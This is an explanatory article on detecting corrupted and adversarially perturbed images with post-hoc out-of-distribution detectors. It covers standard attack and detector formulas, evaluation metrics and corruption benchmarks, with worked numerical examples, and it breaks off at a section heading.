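# Out-of-distribution detection for natural image corruptions versus adversarial perturbations

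## Corrupted images, adversarial images and the task of detection

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. For an image classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list, images from the same source as its training photographs are in-distribution. All others are out-of-distribution (OOD), even if the classifier labels them correctly. Some OOD images show objects that the classifier has no label for. Others show familiar objects in altered pictures. The alteration may be a corruption, such as fog, sensor noise, glare or a tilted camera, which arises independently of the classifier. It may also be an adversarial perturbation, a small change that somebody computes, usually using the classifier's own gradients, to make it mislabel the image.

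Corruption or an adversarial perturbation can change a classifier's right answer to a wrong one with no visible sign of error, so engineers add detectors meant to raise an alarm. A post-hoc detector is added after the classifier has been trained and uses the numbers the classifier computes while producing its answer.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel at each pixel, usually scaled to the range 0 to 1. Inception v3, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels, so its input is 268,203 numbers.

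A neural network passes this list through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned offsets and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations, and they are the next layer's input. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit z, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

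pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the softmax probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 10 to every logit does not change these probabilities. Doubling every logit keeps the ranking the same but raises the top probability to about 0.98, so a high softmax probability partly reflects the scale of a network's logits.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. In the example, it is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 3.17 if the third is. An attacker can look for a change to the image that raises the loss.

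### Covariate and semantic shift

Researchers sort OOD images by what has changed. In a covariate shift, the images look different but the set of correct labels stays the same. Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations*, define it as a change in the distribution of images X that leaves P(Y|X), the probability of each label Y given the image, unchanged. For example, a dog photographed in fog looks different but is still a dog. A different camera or country can cause the same kind of shift. In a semantic shift, the images show classes that the classifier wasn't trained on, such as a zebra shown to a network trained only on cats and dogs.

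At high severity, a corruption can stop being a pure covariate shift because the image no longer has a label to preserve. For example, fog can be thick enough to hide the dog in a photo labelled "dog".

Adversarial perturbations also count as covariate shift, since a person still sees the same object in the picture. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of work on both problems, order covariate shifts by their distance from the training data, with adversarial images closest and changes of style and domain further away. This ordering is based on how images look, whereas a detector works from activations, where a change too faint to see may have grown large. An adversarial image may therefore not be harder to detect than a foggy one, even if it is closer to the training data in this ordering.

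### Families of corruption

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) provides the standard catalogue of image corruptions. Its programs generate 15 types of corruption at five severities each, with random variation where possible, so that the fog, for example, differs from image to image. The paper groups the 15 types into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. A somewhat finer grouping is more useful for comparing detectors, because it separates changes of light and of geometry from the rest.

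| Family | Examples | Everyday cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur | poor focus, frosted windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog | precipitation, ice on the lens |
| Photometric | brightness, contrast | daylight, lighting, the colour of the object |
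| Geometric | rotation, translation, tilt, scaling, elastic stretching | the position and angle of the camera; local distortion |
| Digital | pixelation, JPEG compression | enlarging a small image, lossy storage |

The catalogue has few geometric corruptions. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the 15 corruptions include no rotations, translations or occlusions. Hendrycks and Dietterich included rotation, translation, tilt and scaling in a companion test, but in tiny steps from frame to frame, to check whether a classifier's prediction stays stable.

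These programs do not use the classifier, so an image gets the same fog whichever network will classify it. Corruption tests therefore measure robustness differently from adversarial tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure robustness to corruption as the average probability of a correct answer over images and corruptions, ideally weighting each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Robustness to attack is the accuracy that remains under the worst small change anyone could choose.

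A corruption therefore differs from an attack in how the change was chosen, and an image's appearance doesn't reliably show which it is. Sayyed and colleagues list "unrestricted" attacks that use rotations, brightness changes, shadows or raindrops, which the attacker picks because they fool a particular network. Most experiments on detectors test the simpler case, in which the attacker changes pixel values within a fixed limit.

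### How an attack works

Two measures of size are commonly used for the budget. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 268,203 numbers of an Inception image by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, gives an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 16. Turning one colour channel of one pixel from fully off to fully on gives 1 on both measures. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

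Given a budget ε, the attacker wants the image within distance ε of the original on which the classifier does worst. The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise as that value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each number, and changes each pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient, so the attack takes little compute. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

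A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, puts any value that has left the allowed range back on its edge. A pixel value that starts at 0.500 under a budget of 8/255 may end anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531. Four upward steps of 0.01 would take it to 0.540, and the projection returns it to 0.531. The attack often begins from a random point inside the budget. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 such points around single images, the final losses came out close together. They took this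 as a sign that PGD finds about the worst that any attack based on gradients could find.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a network whose logits were so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounded to zero almost everywhere. This left projected gradient descent (PGD) with almost no gradient to use, so the network looked robust until they divided its logits by a constant. An attack can therefore fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is badly tuned.

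Three other attacks recur in tests of detectors:

- AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's answer to that problem, combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size with two attacks of other kinds, one of which uses no gradients at all.
- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the boundary between classes as flat, takes the shortest step to it, and repeats until the label changes.
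- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that lasts until the class the attacker wants has the largest logit.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, whereas PGD raises the loss as much as it can within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. An image from DeepFool sits just across the boundary between two classes, while one from PGD may lie deep inside the wrong class. A detector that uses the classifier's confidence will therefore receive quite different scores for the two images.

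All of these formulas except the gradient-free part of AutoAttack require a white-box attacker, who has the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker, who lacks this access, can send the network many queries and search by trial. Another option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it, and uses the resulting images on the target. These images often fool the target too, though less reliably than white-box attacks do. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box and transferred ones.

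Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish images made to fool the classifier from images made to evade the detector. The second kind is harder to defend against because the attacker follows the gradient of the detector's score. Ordinary PGD images are of the first kind, so a detector that does well on them may still fail on the second.

### Size and direction

A brightness change that adds 0.2 to every pixel value in an Inception image has an L2 norm of about 104, more than six times that of an attack at 8/255. Yet the classifier often classifies the brighter image correctly and misclassifies the attacked one, because the two changes are in different directions.

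Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn, because every change pushes the output the same way. Random noise of the same size pushes up as often as down, so its expected effect on the output is zero. With ε = 0.007, 268,203 inputs and weights that all have size 0.01, the attack moves the output by about 19, while noise that adds or subtracts ε at random typically moves it by about 0.04. The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, here about 518.

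Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of Classifiers*, proved that the same square-root relation holds for real classifiers, provided the boundary between classes is not too curved. If the nearest point of the boundary is at distance r from an image with d numbers, a change in a random direction must be of the order of √d times r to flip the label. Their bounds for a single random direction are loose, but experiments on trained networks agreed well with the estimates. DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, shows how small r can be. On GoogLeNet, its average perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image vector, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. Since d is about 150,000 for that network, random noise would have to be very roughly three quarters of the length of the image vector to change the label.

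The linear account assumes that a network behaves linearly in the region between an image and its FGSM version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found it false, with networks less linear along the attack's direction than along random ones. The gap between adversarial and random directions still holds, since the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues allows for some curvature. But the theorem covers only random directions, and of the corruptions in the table only noise comes close to that. Fog and blur have structure and can remove the features a classifier uses. They do their damage through their size and the loss of content, without using the gradient.

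### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each image a score and compares it with a threshold. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) defines this rule with high scores for normal images, while other papers give high scores to anomalous ones. Suppose a detector that gives anomalous images high scores rates five normal and five changed images as follows.

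| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 |
| Changed | 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen changed image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counted as half. Here there are 25 pairs. The changed image at 0.35 scores higher than three of the normal images, those at 0.50 and 0.60 score higher than four each, and the top two score higher than all five. The changed image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

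An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score altered images as more normal than unaltered ones, which can happen with adversarial attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network, Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM with ε = 0.1 caused errors on 87% of images, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. A detector that flags low confidence will miss such images. Reversing the score would raise an AUROC of 0.2 to 0.8, but it would also lower an AUROC of 0.9 on foggy images to 0.1, so it does not help a detector that has to handle both.

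AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a working system has to use one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the error rate on one group when the threshold is set so that the detector classifies 95% of the other group correctly. Lower is better. With five images in each group, reaching 95% requires classifying all five correctly. To accept every normal image in the example, the detector must accept scores up to 0.70. It then also accepts the changed images at 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60, so the FPR95 is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

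That calculation treats the normal images as the "positive" group, as do *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats the OOD images as positive. The threshold must then drop to 0.35 to catch every changed image, and the error rate is the share of normal images that set off a false alarm, which is 40% (those at 0.40 and 0.70). The same detector on the same ten images therefore has an FPR95 of 60% or 40%, depending on the convention. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found both conventions in the literature and warned that they produce different metrics under one name. AUROC is 0.84 under either convention, provided the score is also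 reversed when the groups are swapped.

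## How a detector scores an image from a network's activations

A post-hoc detector turns some of the numbers inside a classifier into one score per image. Most of the scores in the experiments come from the last two layers. The penultimate layer, the one before the logits, produces a list of activations a, often called the feature vector. The last layer computes the logits from it:

z = Wa + b

Here W holds the layer's weights and b its offsets. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many of the experiments use, has 2,048 activations in its penultimate layer. It produces 1,000 logits when it classifies images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

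Confidence-based scores use the logits or the softmax probabilities. Distance-based scores measure how far an image's activations lie from those of the training images. The two can disagree because W discards information. A matrix that maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits sends at least 1,048 independent directions to zero, so the feature vector can move along any of them without changing the logits. Such a move can change a distance-based score but not a confidence-based one. It also leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged, so it does no harm by itself.

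In the formulas below a high score means a normal image, and a large distance means an anomalous one.

### Scores from logits and probabilities

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the class that the network predicts:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect images that the classifier gets wrong and images from a different source than the training data. They studied adversarial images separately. They also warned against treating MSP as the probability that the answer is right, because their handwritten-digit classifier gave pure Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%. MSP can still work for detection if unfamiliar images tend to get lower values than familiar ones, since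 only the ranking matters.

MSP runs into trouble when there are many similar classes. A clear photograph of a dog may give two similar breeds equally high logits, and the MSP is then at most 0.5, although nothing about the picture is unfamiliar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore proposed the largest logit itself:

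MaxLogit(x) = maxᵢ zᵢ

MaxLogit uses only the largest logit, so a second high logit does not lower the score. It was designed to detect objects of unknown classes, including strange objects that fill only a small part of a driving scene.

The energy score, by Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T)

T is a temperature, usually 1. In-distribution images tend to have low energy, so detectors use −E as the score. The largest logit dominates the sum, which makes −E a smoothed version of MaxLogit. With T = 1 and K classes, it exceeds the largest logit by at most log K. The exact relation to MSP is

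log MSP(x) = maxᵢ zᵢ + E(x)

so MSP retains only the small difference between the largest logit and −E, and loses the level of both. Liu and colleagues show what this can cost with two images given to a CIFAR-10 network. A CIFAR-10 photograph had an MSP of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but −E was 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training images because it raises the logit of the correct class. But training also lowers the other logits, and the cross-entropy loss does not change if every logit rises by the same amount, so the loss alone doesn't determine an image's energy. The score works only because trained networks tend to give familiar images larger logits.

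ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax, and it alters the image slightly before scoring it:

S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The score is S(x̃; T). The second formula is FGSM with the opposite aim. It changes each pixel value in the direction that makes the network more confident in the class it already predicts. For small ε, log S rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. This rise tends to be larger for in-distribution images, which separates their scores from those of out-of-distribution images.

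The temperature is often as high as 1,000. All the probabilities then lie close to 1/K, and a good approximation is

S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − (1/T) Σᵢ (z_max − zᵢ))

where z_max is the largest logit. Apart from the change to the image, ODIN then ranks images almost entirely by the average gap between the top logit and the rest. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes that gap as a score in its own right, LogitGap, on the ground that OOD images tend to have a lower top logit and higher remaining ones. The creators of ODIN, like those of MaxLogit and energy, had new kinds of image in mind, not attacks.

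### Worked example: one very large logit

The table below applies these scores to five invented sets of three logits. It uses the average gap in place of ODIN's score at a high temperature and leaves out ODIN's change to the image.

| Image | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | −E | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 4 | 4.17 | 2.5 |
| One very large logit | 12, 2, 1 | 0.9999 | 12 | 12.00 | 10.5 |
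| Every logit raised by 10 | 14, 12, 11 | 0.84 | 14 | 14.17 | 2.5 |
| Every logit halved | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63 | 2 | 2.46 | 1.25 |
| Two classes tied | 3, 3, 1 | 0.47 | 3 | 3.76 | 1.0 |

The ordinary image has the same logits as the earlier softmax example, so its MSP is 0.84. The exponentials of its logits sum to 54.6 + 7.4 + 2.7 = 64.7, so −E is log 64.7 = 4.17. Raising the first logit to 12 makes its exponential about 162,755, while the other two add only about 10. MSP rises to 0.9999 and −E to 12.00. The image with one very large logit therefore looks more normal than the ordinary image on all four scores.

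These formulas don't depend on whether the class with the large logit is the right one. PGD can produce a large logit for a wrong class, since raising that logit is one way to raise the loss. A DeepFool image is more likely to have two nearly equal logits, as in the last row. All four scores fall there, but MSP drops from 0.84 to 0.47, while −E drops only from 4.17 to 3.76.

Fog that weakens the features a network relies on might shrink all the logits, as in the fourth row, and every score falls there too. Scores of this kind are therefore well suited to detecting corruptions that lower a network's confidence, but poorly suited to detecting attacks that make its confidence high.

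### Reshaping the activations before scoring

Activation shaping methods change the feature vector, compute the logits from the changed vector, and then compute a score from those logits, usually the energy score. They therefore belong with the confidence-based methods.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, compared the penultimate activations of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with those on photographs of plants from another collection. On the ImageNet images the average activation was nearly the same from unit to unit. On the OOD images some units had sharp peaks, which could produce large logits and false confidence. ReAct cuts off the peaks:

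āⱼ = min(aⱼ, c)

The limit c is a percentile of the activations on in-distribution images. At the 90th percentile, c was 1.00 for this network. ReAct discards the part of an activation above c, which also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%. A system can avoid this loss by using the original activations to classify any image the detector accepts.

ASH, by Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removes small activations instead of limiting large ones. It finds the p-th percentile of one image's own activations and sets everything below it to zero. In the ImageNet experiments p was 65 or 90, depending on the version. Each of the three versions treats the surviving activations differently:

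- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, the original sum of the activations divided by the number that survive.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the activations before pruning divided by the sum of the survivors.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, argued that the scaling helps and the pruning hurts. Their method, SCALE, computes the same r but multiplies every activation by exp(r) and removes none. They say this preserves the order of the logits and therefore the classifier's answer. That is guaranteed only when the offsets b are zero, because the scaling doesn't apply to them, but when one class leads clearly, only large offsets can change the answer.

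The table applies the three methods to a layer with only four activations to show what they have in common. One image produces fairly even activations and the other produces a peak, but both sets total 10. Each result is followed by the new total in brackets. The limit c is 3, and pruning removes half the activations.

| Method | Even activations | Peaked activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 2, 2 (10) | 5, 3, 1, 1 (10) |
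| ReAct | 3, 3, 2, 2 (10) | 3, 3, 1, 1 (8) |
| ASH-S | 15.9, 15.9, 0, 0 (31.8) | 17.5, 10.5, 0, 0 (27.9) |
| SCALE | 15.9, 15.9, 10.6, 10.6 (52.9) | 17.5, 10.5, 3.5, 3.5 (34.9) |

For the even activations, r is 10/6, so the factor is exp(1.67) = 5.29. For the peaked activations, r is 10/8 and the factor is 3.49. All three methods give the even image the larger total, and SCALE separates the two most. Larger activations tend to produce larger logits and a higher −E, so the even image will usually score as more normal.

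This only helps if normal images have more even activations. Xu and colleagues assume they do, meaning that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for in-distribution activations. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, checked four standard combinations of network and data and found that three violate this assumption. They also found that the method can fail when a network's penultimate activations can be negative, as in many recent architectures. For example, activations of 4, 1, −2 and −3 add up to 0, so r is 0 and the scaling factor is 1, however strongly the first unit responded.

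RAS replaces an image's largest activation with the average largest activation of the training images, its second largest with the average second largest, and so on. It needs no percentile cutoff, but it discards the activations' sizes and keeps only their order.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived shaping rules from assumptions about how OOD activations are distributed. In their theory, clipping large values, as ReAct does, suits noisier OOD data, while pruning small values suits OOD activations with heavier tails. Blurred or attacked photographs need not satisfy either assumption, and ReAct, ASH and SCALE were designed around images of new classes. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, point out that images of new classes tend to produce short feature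 vectors but attacks may produce abnormally long ones, so a score that rises with length can help detect new classes but hinder the detection of attacks.

### Distance from the training images

The best-known distance-based detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, hence its abbreviation MDS. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built it to catch both OOD and adversarial images. It runs the training images through the finished network and records their feature vectors. It then computes the mean vector μₖ of each class k and one covariance matrix C that all classes share:

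C = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − mᵢ)(aᵢ − mᵢ)ᵀ

where N is the number of training images and mᵢ is the mean of the class that image i belongs to. The matrix describes how far, and in which directions, images typically stray from the centre of their class. For a new image with feature vector a, the squared distance to class k and the score are

dₖ²(a) = (a − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − μₖ)

MDS(x) = −minₖ dₖ²(a)

The method models each class's activations as a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance shared by all classes, and the score measures how far the image's activations lie from the nearest class. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier's features can also follow many other distributions. After a ReLU, activations are never negative, so they can't be exactly Gaussian.

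MDS does not use the last layer's weights or the network's predicted class. It can flag an image that the network classifies with complete confidence if the image's activations are far from those of the training images.

The same calculation works at earlier layers. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a small map of where one feature appears. Lee and colleagues average each map to get one number per channel, which discards the features' positions. They compute a score Mₗ at each layer l and combine the scores in a weighted sum, Σₗ wₗMₗ. Early layers often gave better scores than the last one, including for DeepFool images. Before scoring, the method can change the image slightly, as ODIN does, but in the direction that raises the Mahalanobis score.

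### Worked example: a wide axis and a narrow axis

The effect of C⁻¹ is easiest to see along the covariance matrix's own axes, the eigenvectors. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, write the squared distance as a sum over them:

d² = Σⱼ lⱼ²/λⱼ

Here lⱼ is the image's displacement from the class mean along axis j, and λⱼ is the variance of the training images along that axis. In a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 25 and 0.04 (standard deviations of 5 and 0.2), a shift of 1 along the wide axis adds 1²/25 = 0.04 to the squared distance. The same shift along the narrow axis adds 1²/0.04 = 25. The two shifts are equal in Euclidean distance, but the second counts 625 times as much here because training images often lie at least 1 from the mean along the wide axis and almost never do along the narrow one.

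MDS is therefore sensitive to small changes in directions where the training images hardly vary. But a real layer has many axes, so a change must add a lot to the total to be noticeable. For Gaussian features, each axis contributes 1 on average, so 2,048 axes give an average total of 2,048 with a standard deviation of about 64. An extra 25 on one axis would be well within this variation, while an extra 25 on each of ten axes would add 250, or about four standard deviations. Estimation errors also have a larger effect on axes with little variance. If the variance estimated from the training images were 0.02 and the true value were 0.04, a shift of 1 would add 50 instead of 25.

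Ren and colleagues wanted to detect near-OOD images, which show new classes that resemble the known ones. They found that the many axes on which such images look normal drowned out the few that revealed them. Their relative Mahalanobis score (RMDS) subtracts the distance to a single background Gaussian fitted to all the training images without regard to class:

RMDS(x) = −minₖ (dₖ²(a) − d₀²(a))

where d₀² is the squared distance to the background. On an axis where the class Gaussians and the background nearly coincide, the two terms cancel.

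Now suppose the example has two equally common classes, with means at +10 and −10 on the wide axis and 0 on the narrow one. The background variance is then 25 + 100 = 125 on the wide axis and still 0.04 on the narrow one. The next table gives distances, so larger numbers indicate more anomalous inputs.

| Position of the image | Nearest class | Background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a class mean (10, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
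| Shifted by 1 on the narrow axis (10, 1) | 25 | 25.8 | −0.8 |
| Halfway between the classes (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

MDS gives the narrow-axis shift a higher anomaly score than the point between the classes. RMDS reverses that order and cannot distinguish the shifted image from one at the class mean. Ren and colleagues wanted this behavior for detecting new classes, which may well combine features of known ones. But if a corruption or an attack appears mainly along narrow axes that all classes share, RMDS subtracts the signal that would reveal it.

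The k-nearest-neighbours detector (KNN) avoids the Gaussian assumption. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it, the score depends on the distance from the image's feature vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors:

KNN(x) = −‖a − a₍ₖ₎‖

The usual version of KNN scales each penultimate-layer vector to length 1, keeping only its direction. It ignores class labels and uses only one of the distances to the training vectors. Unlike MDS, KNN does not enlarge the narrow axes, so without the scaling to length 1, moving a feature vector by 1 in any direction changes its distance to any training vector by at most 1. KNN was originally tested on images of unfamiliar objects, scenes and textures.

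### Scores that combine both kinds of evidence

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds a distance to the energy score. Guglielmo and Masana give its formula as

ViM(x) = −α‖a^⊥‖ + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The second term is −E. The first is the length of a^⊥, the part of a that lies outside the principal subspace, multiplied by a constant α that puts it on the same scale as the logits. The principal subspace is the set of directions in which the training activations vary most. ViM thus uses the penultimate layer twice, once directly and once through the logits. Its inventors designed it to detect new classes.

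If the principal subspace in the two-dimensional example is the wide axis, a shift of 1 along the narrow axis lowers the ViM score by α. A shift along the wide axis leaves the first term unchanged. ViM does not divide by the variance within the discarded directions, so it is not especially sensitive to the narrowest of them. It also has the same weakness as the energy score. In the logit example, the very large logit raised −E from 4.17 to 12.00, so α‖a^⊥‖ would have to rise by more than 7.83 for ViM to rate that image less normal than the ordinary one.

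The Gram-matrix detector uses several layers and looks at which features occur together. If Fᵢₛ is the activation of channel i at position s, the entries of a layer's Gram matrix are

Gᵢⱼ = Σₛ FᵢₛFⱼₛ

For each class, the detector records the smallest and largest value of each entry across the training images. For a new image, it adds up how far the entries fall outside the ranges for the class the network predicts. If that prediction is wrong, the detector compares the image with the wrong class. This could help the detector catch an attacked image, since the image's early activations may still resemble those of its true class.

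Gram matrices discard where in the image a feature appears, but they retain whether two channels are active at the same positions, which averaging loses. Suppose two channels each have activations of 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions. Their shared entry in the matrix is 2. If the second channel changes to 0, 1, 0, 1, that entry falls to 0, but both channels still average 0.5, so the averaged activations that MDS uses in convolutional layers would not change. Like KNN and ViM, the Gram matrix method came out of work on images from other datasets.

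### Which scores need examples of anomalies

Every score needs a threshold, which engineers can set using only normal images. Some scores have other settings too, and in the original work on three of the methods, these were chosen using abnormal images.

| Score | Taken from training images | Further settings and how to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, MaxLogit, energy | nothing | none, with T = 1 |
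| ODIN | nothing | T and ε; originally tuned on images from each OOD dataset |
| ReAct | a percentile of the activations | which percentile; originally tuned on images of pure noise |
| ASH, SCALE | nothing | pruning percentage; usually tuned on OOD images |
| MDS, one layer | class means, shared covariance | none |
| MDS, several layers | the same at each layer | layer weights; originally fitted to examples of anomalies |
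| RMDS | class and overall means and covariances | none |
| KNN | feature vectors | k |
| ViM | principal subspace, α | size of the subspace |
| Gram matrices | ranges for each class | none that require anomalies |

The original ODIN experiments used 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset to choose among 10 temperatures and 21 values of ε. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, this search was repeated for every dataset, so the detector had a different ε for each kind of anomaly. When a detector is in use, the kind of anomaly isn't known in advance.

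The original Mahalanobis detector relied more heavily on known anomalies. Lee and colleagues weighted the network's layers using logistic regression, a simple classifier that learned from validation images which layers best separated normal images from abnormal ones. They reported that weights fitted to FGSM images also worked on other attacks, and that tuning with in-distribution images alone worked too. A result labeled "Mahalanobis" may therefore come from a detector tuned on examples of the anomalies it was tested on, or from one that had seen no such examples.

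Guille-Escuret and colleagues avoided such training by testing three fixed versions of MDS: one on the output of the first block of layers, one on the last layer, and one that averages all layers with equal weights. For ODIN they used the defaults T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014, but acknowledged that earlier researchers had tuned these on new classes.

Most of these methods were developed with little use of corrupted photographs or adversarial attacks. Lorenz and colleagues list the main datasets on which 16 post-hoc detectors were originally tested. Only the entry for MDS includes adversarial images, and no entry includes corrupted images of the training classes.

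## The benchmarks and the disagreement over what should be flagged

Testing a detector on corrupted and attacked images requires a collection of such images and a rule for which ones it should flag. Several collections exist, but researchers disagree about the rule, and the same detector scores can look excellent under one rule and no better than guessing under another.

### Collections of corrupted images

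ImageNet-C applies Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions to each ImageNet validation photograph at five severities, giving 75 altered copies. The first version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), allows training on anything except these 75 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a classifier performs on unfamiliar corruptions. The paper supplies four extra corruptions for training and tuning, one each for noise, blur, weather and digital effects.

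The same severity level isn't equally strong for every corruption. Fog often hides an object more than a brightness change does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging. AUROC has no such correction. A detector that does better on fog than on brightness at severity 3 may do so only because the fog changed the images more.

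CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, which are only 32 by 32 pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness on images this small did not predict robustness on larger ones, so results from detectors tested only on CIFAR-10-C may not hold for larger images.

ImageNet-P, the companion to ImageNet-C, includes the rotations and translations that ImageNet-C lacks. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) lists its ten changes: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, snow, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. CIFAR-10-P, the version for small images, also includes shear, which slants the picture. The P collections use sequences of frames instead of five severity levels, and some frames barely differ from the original, so a detector's result depends on which frames the researchers score.

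### Collections built for testing detectors

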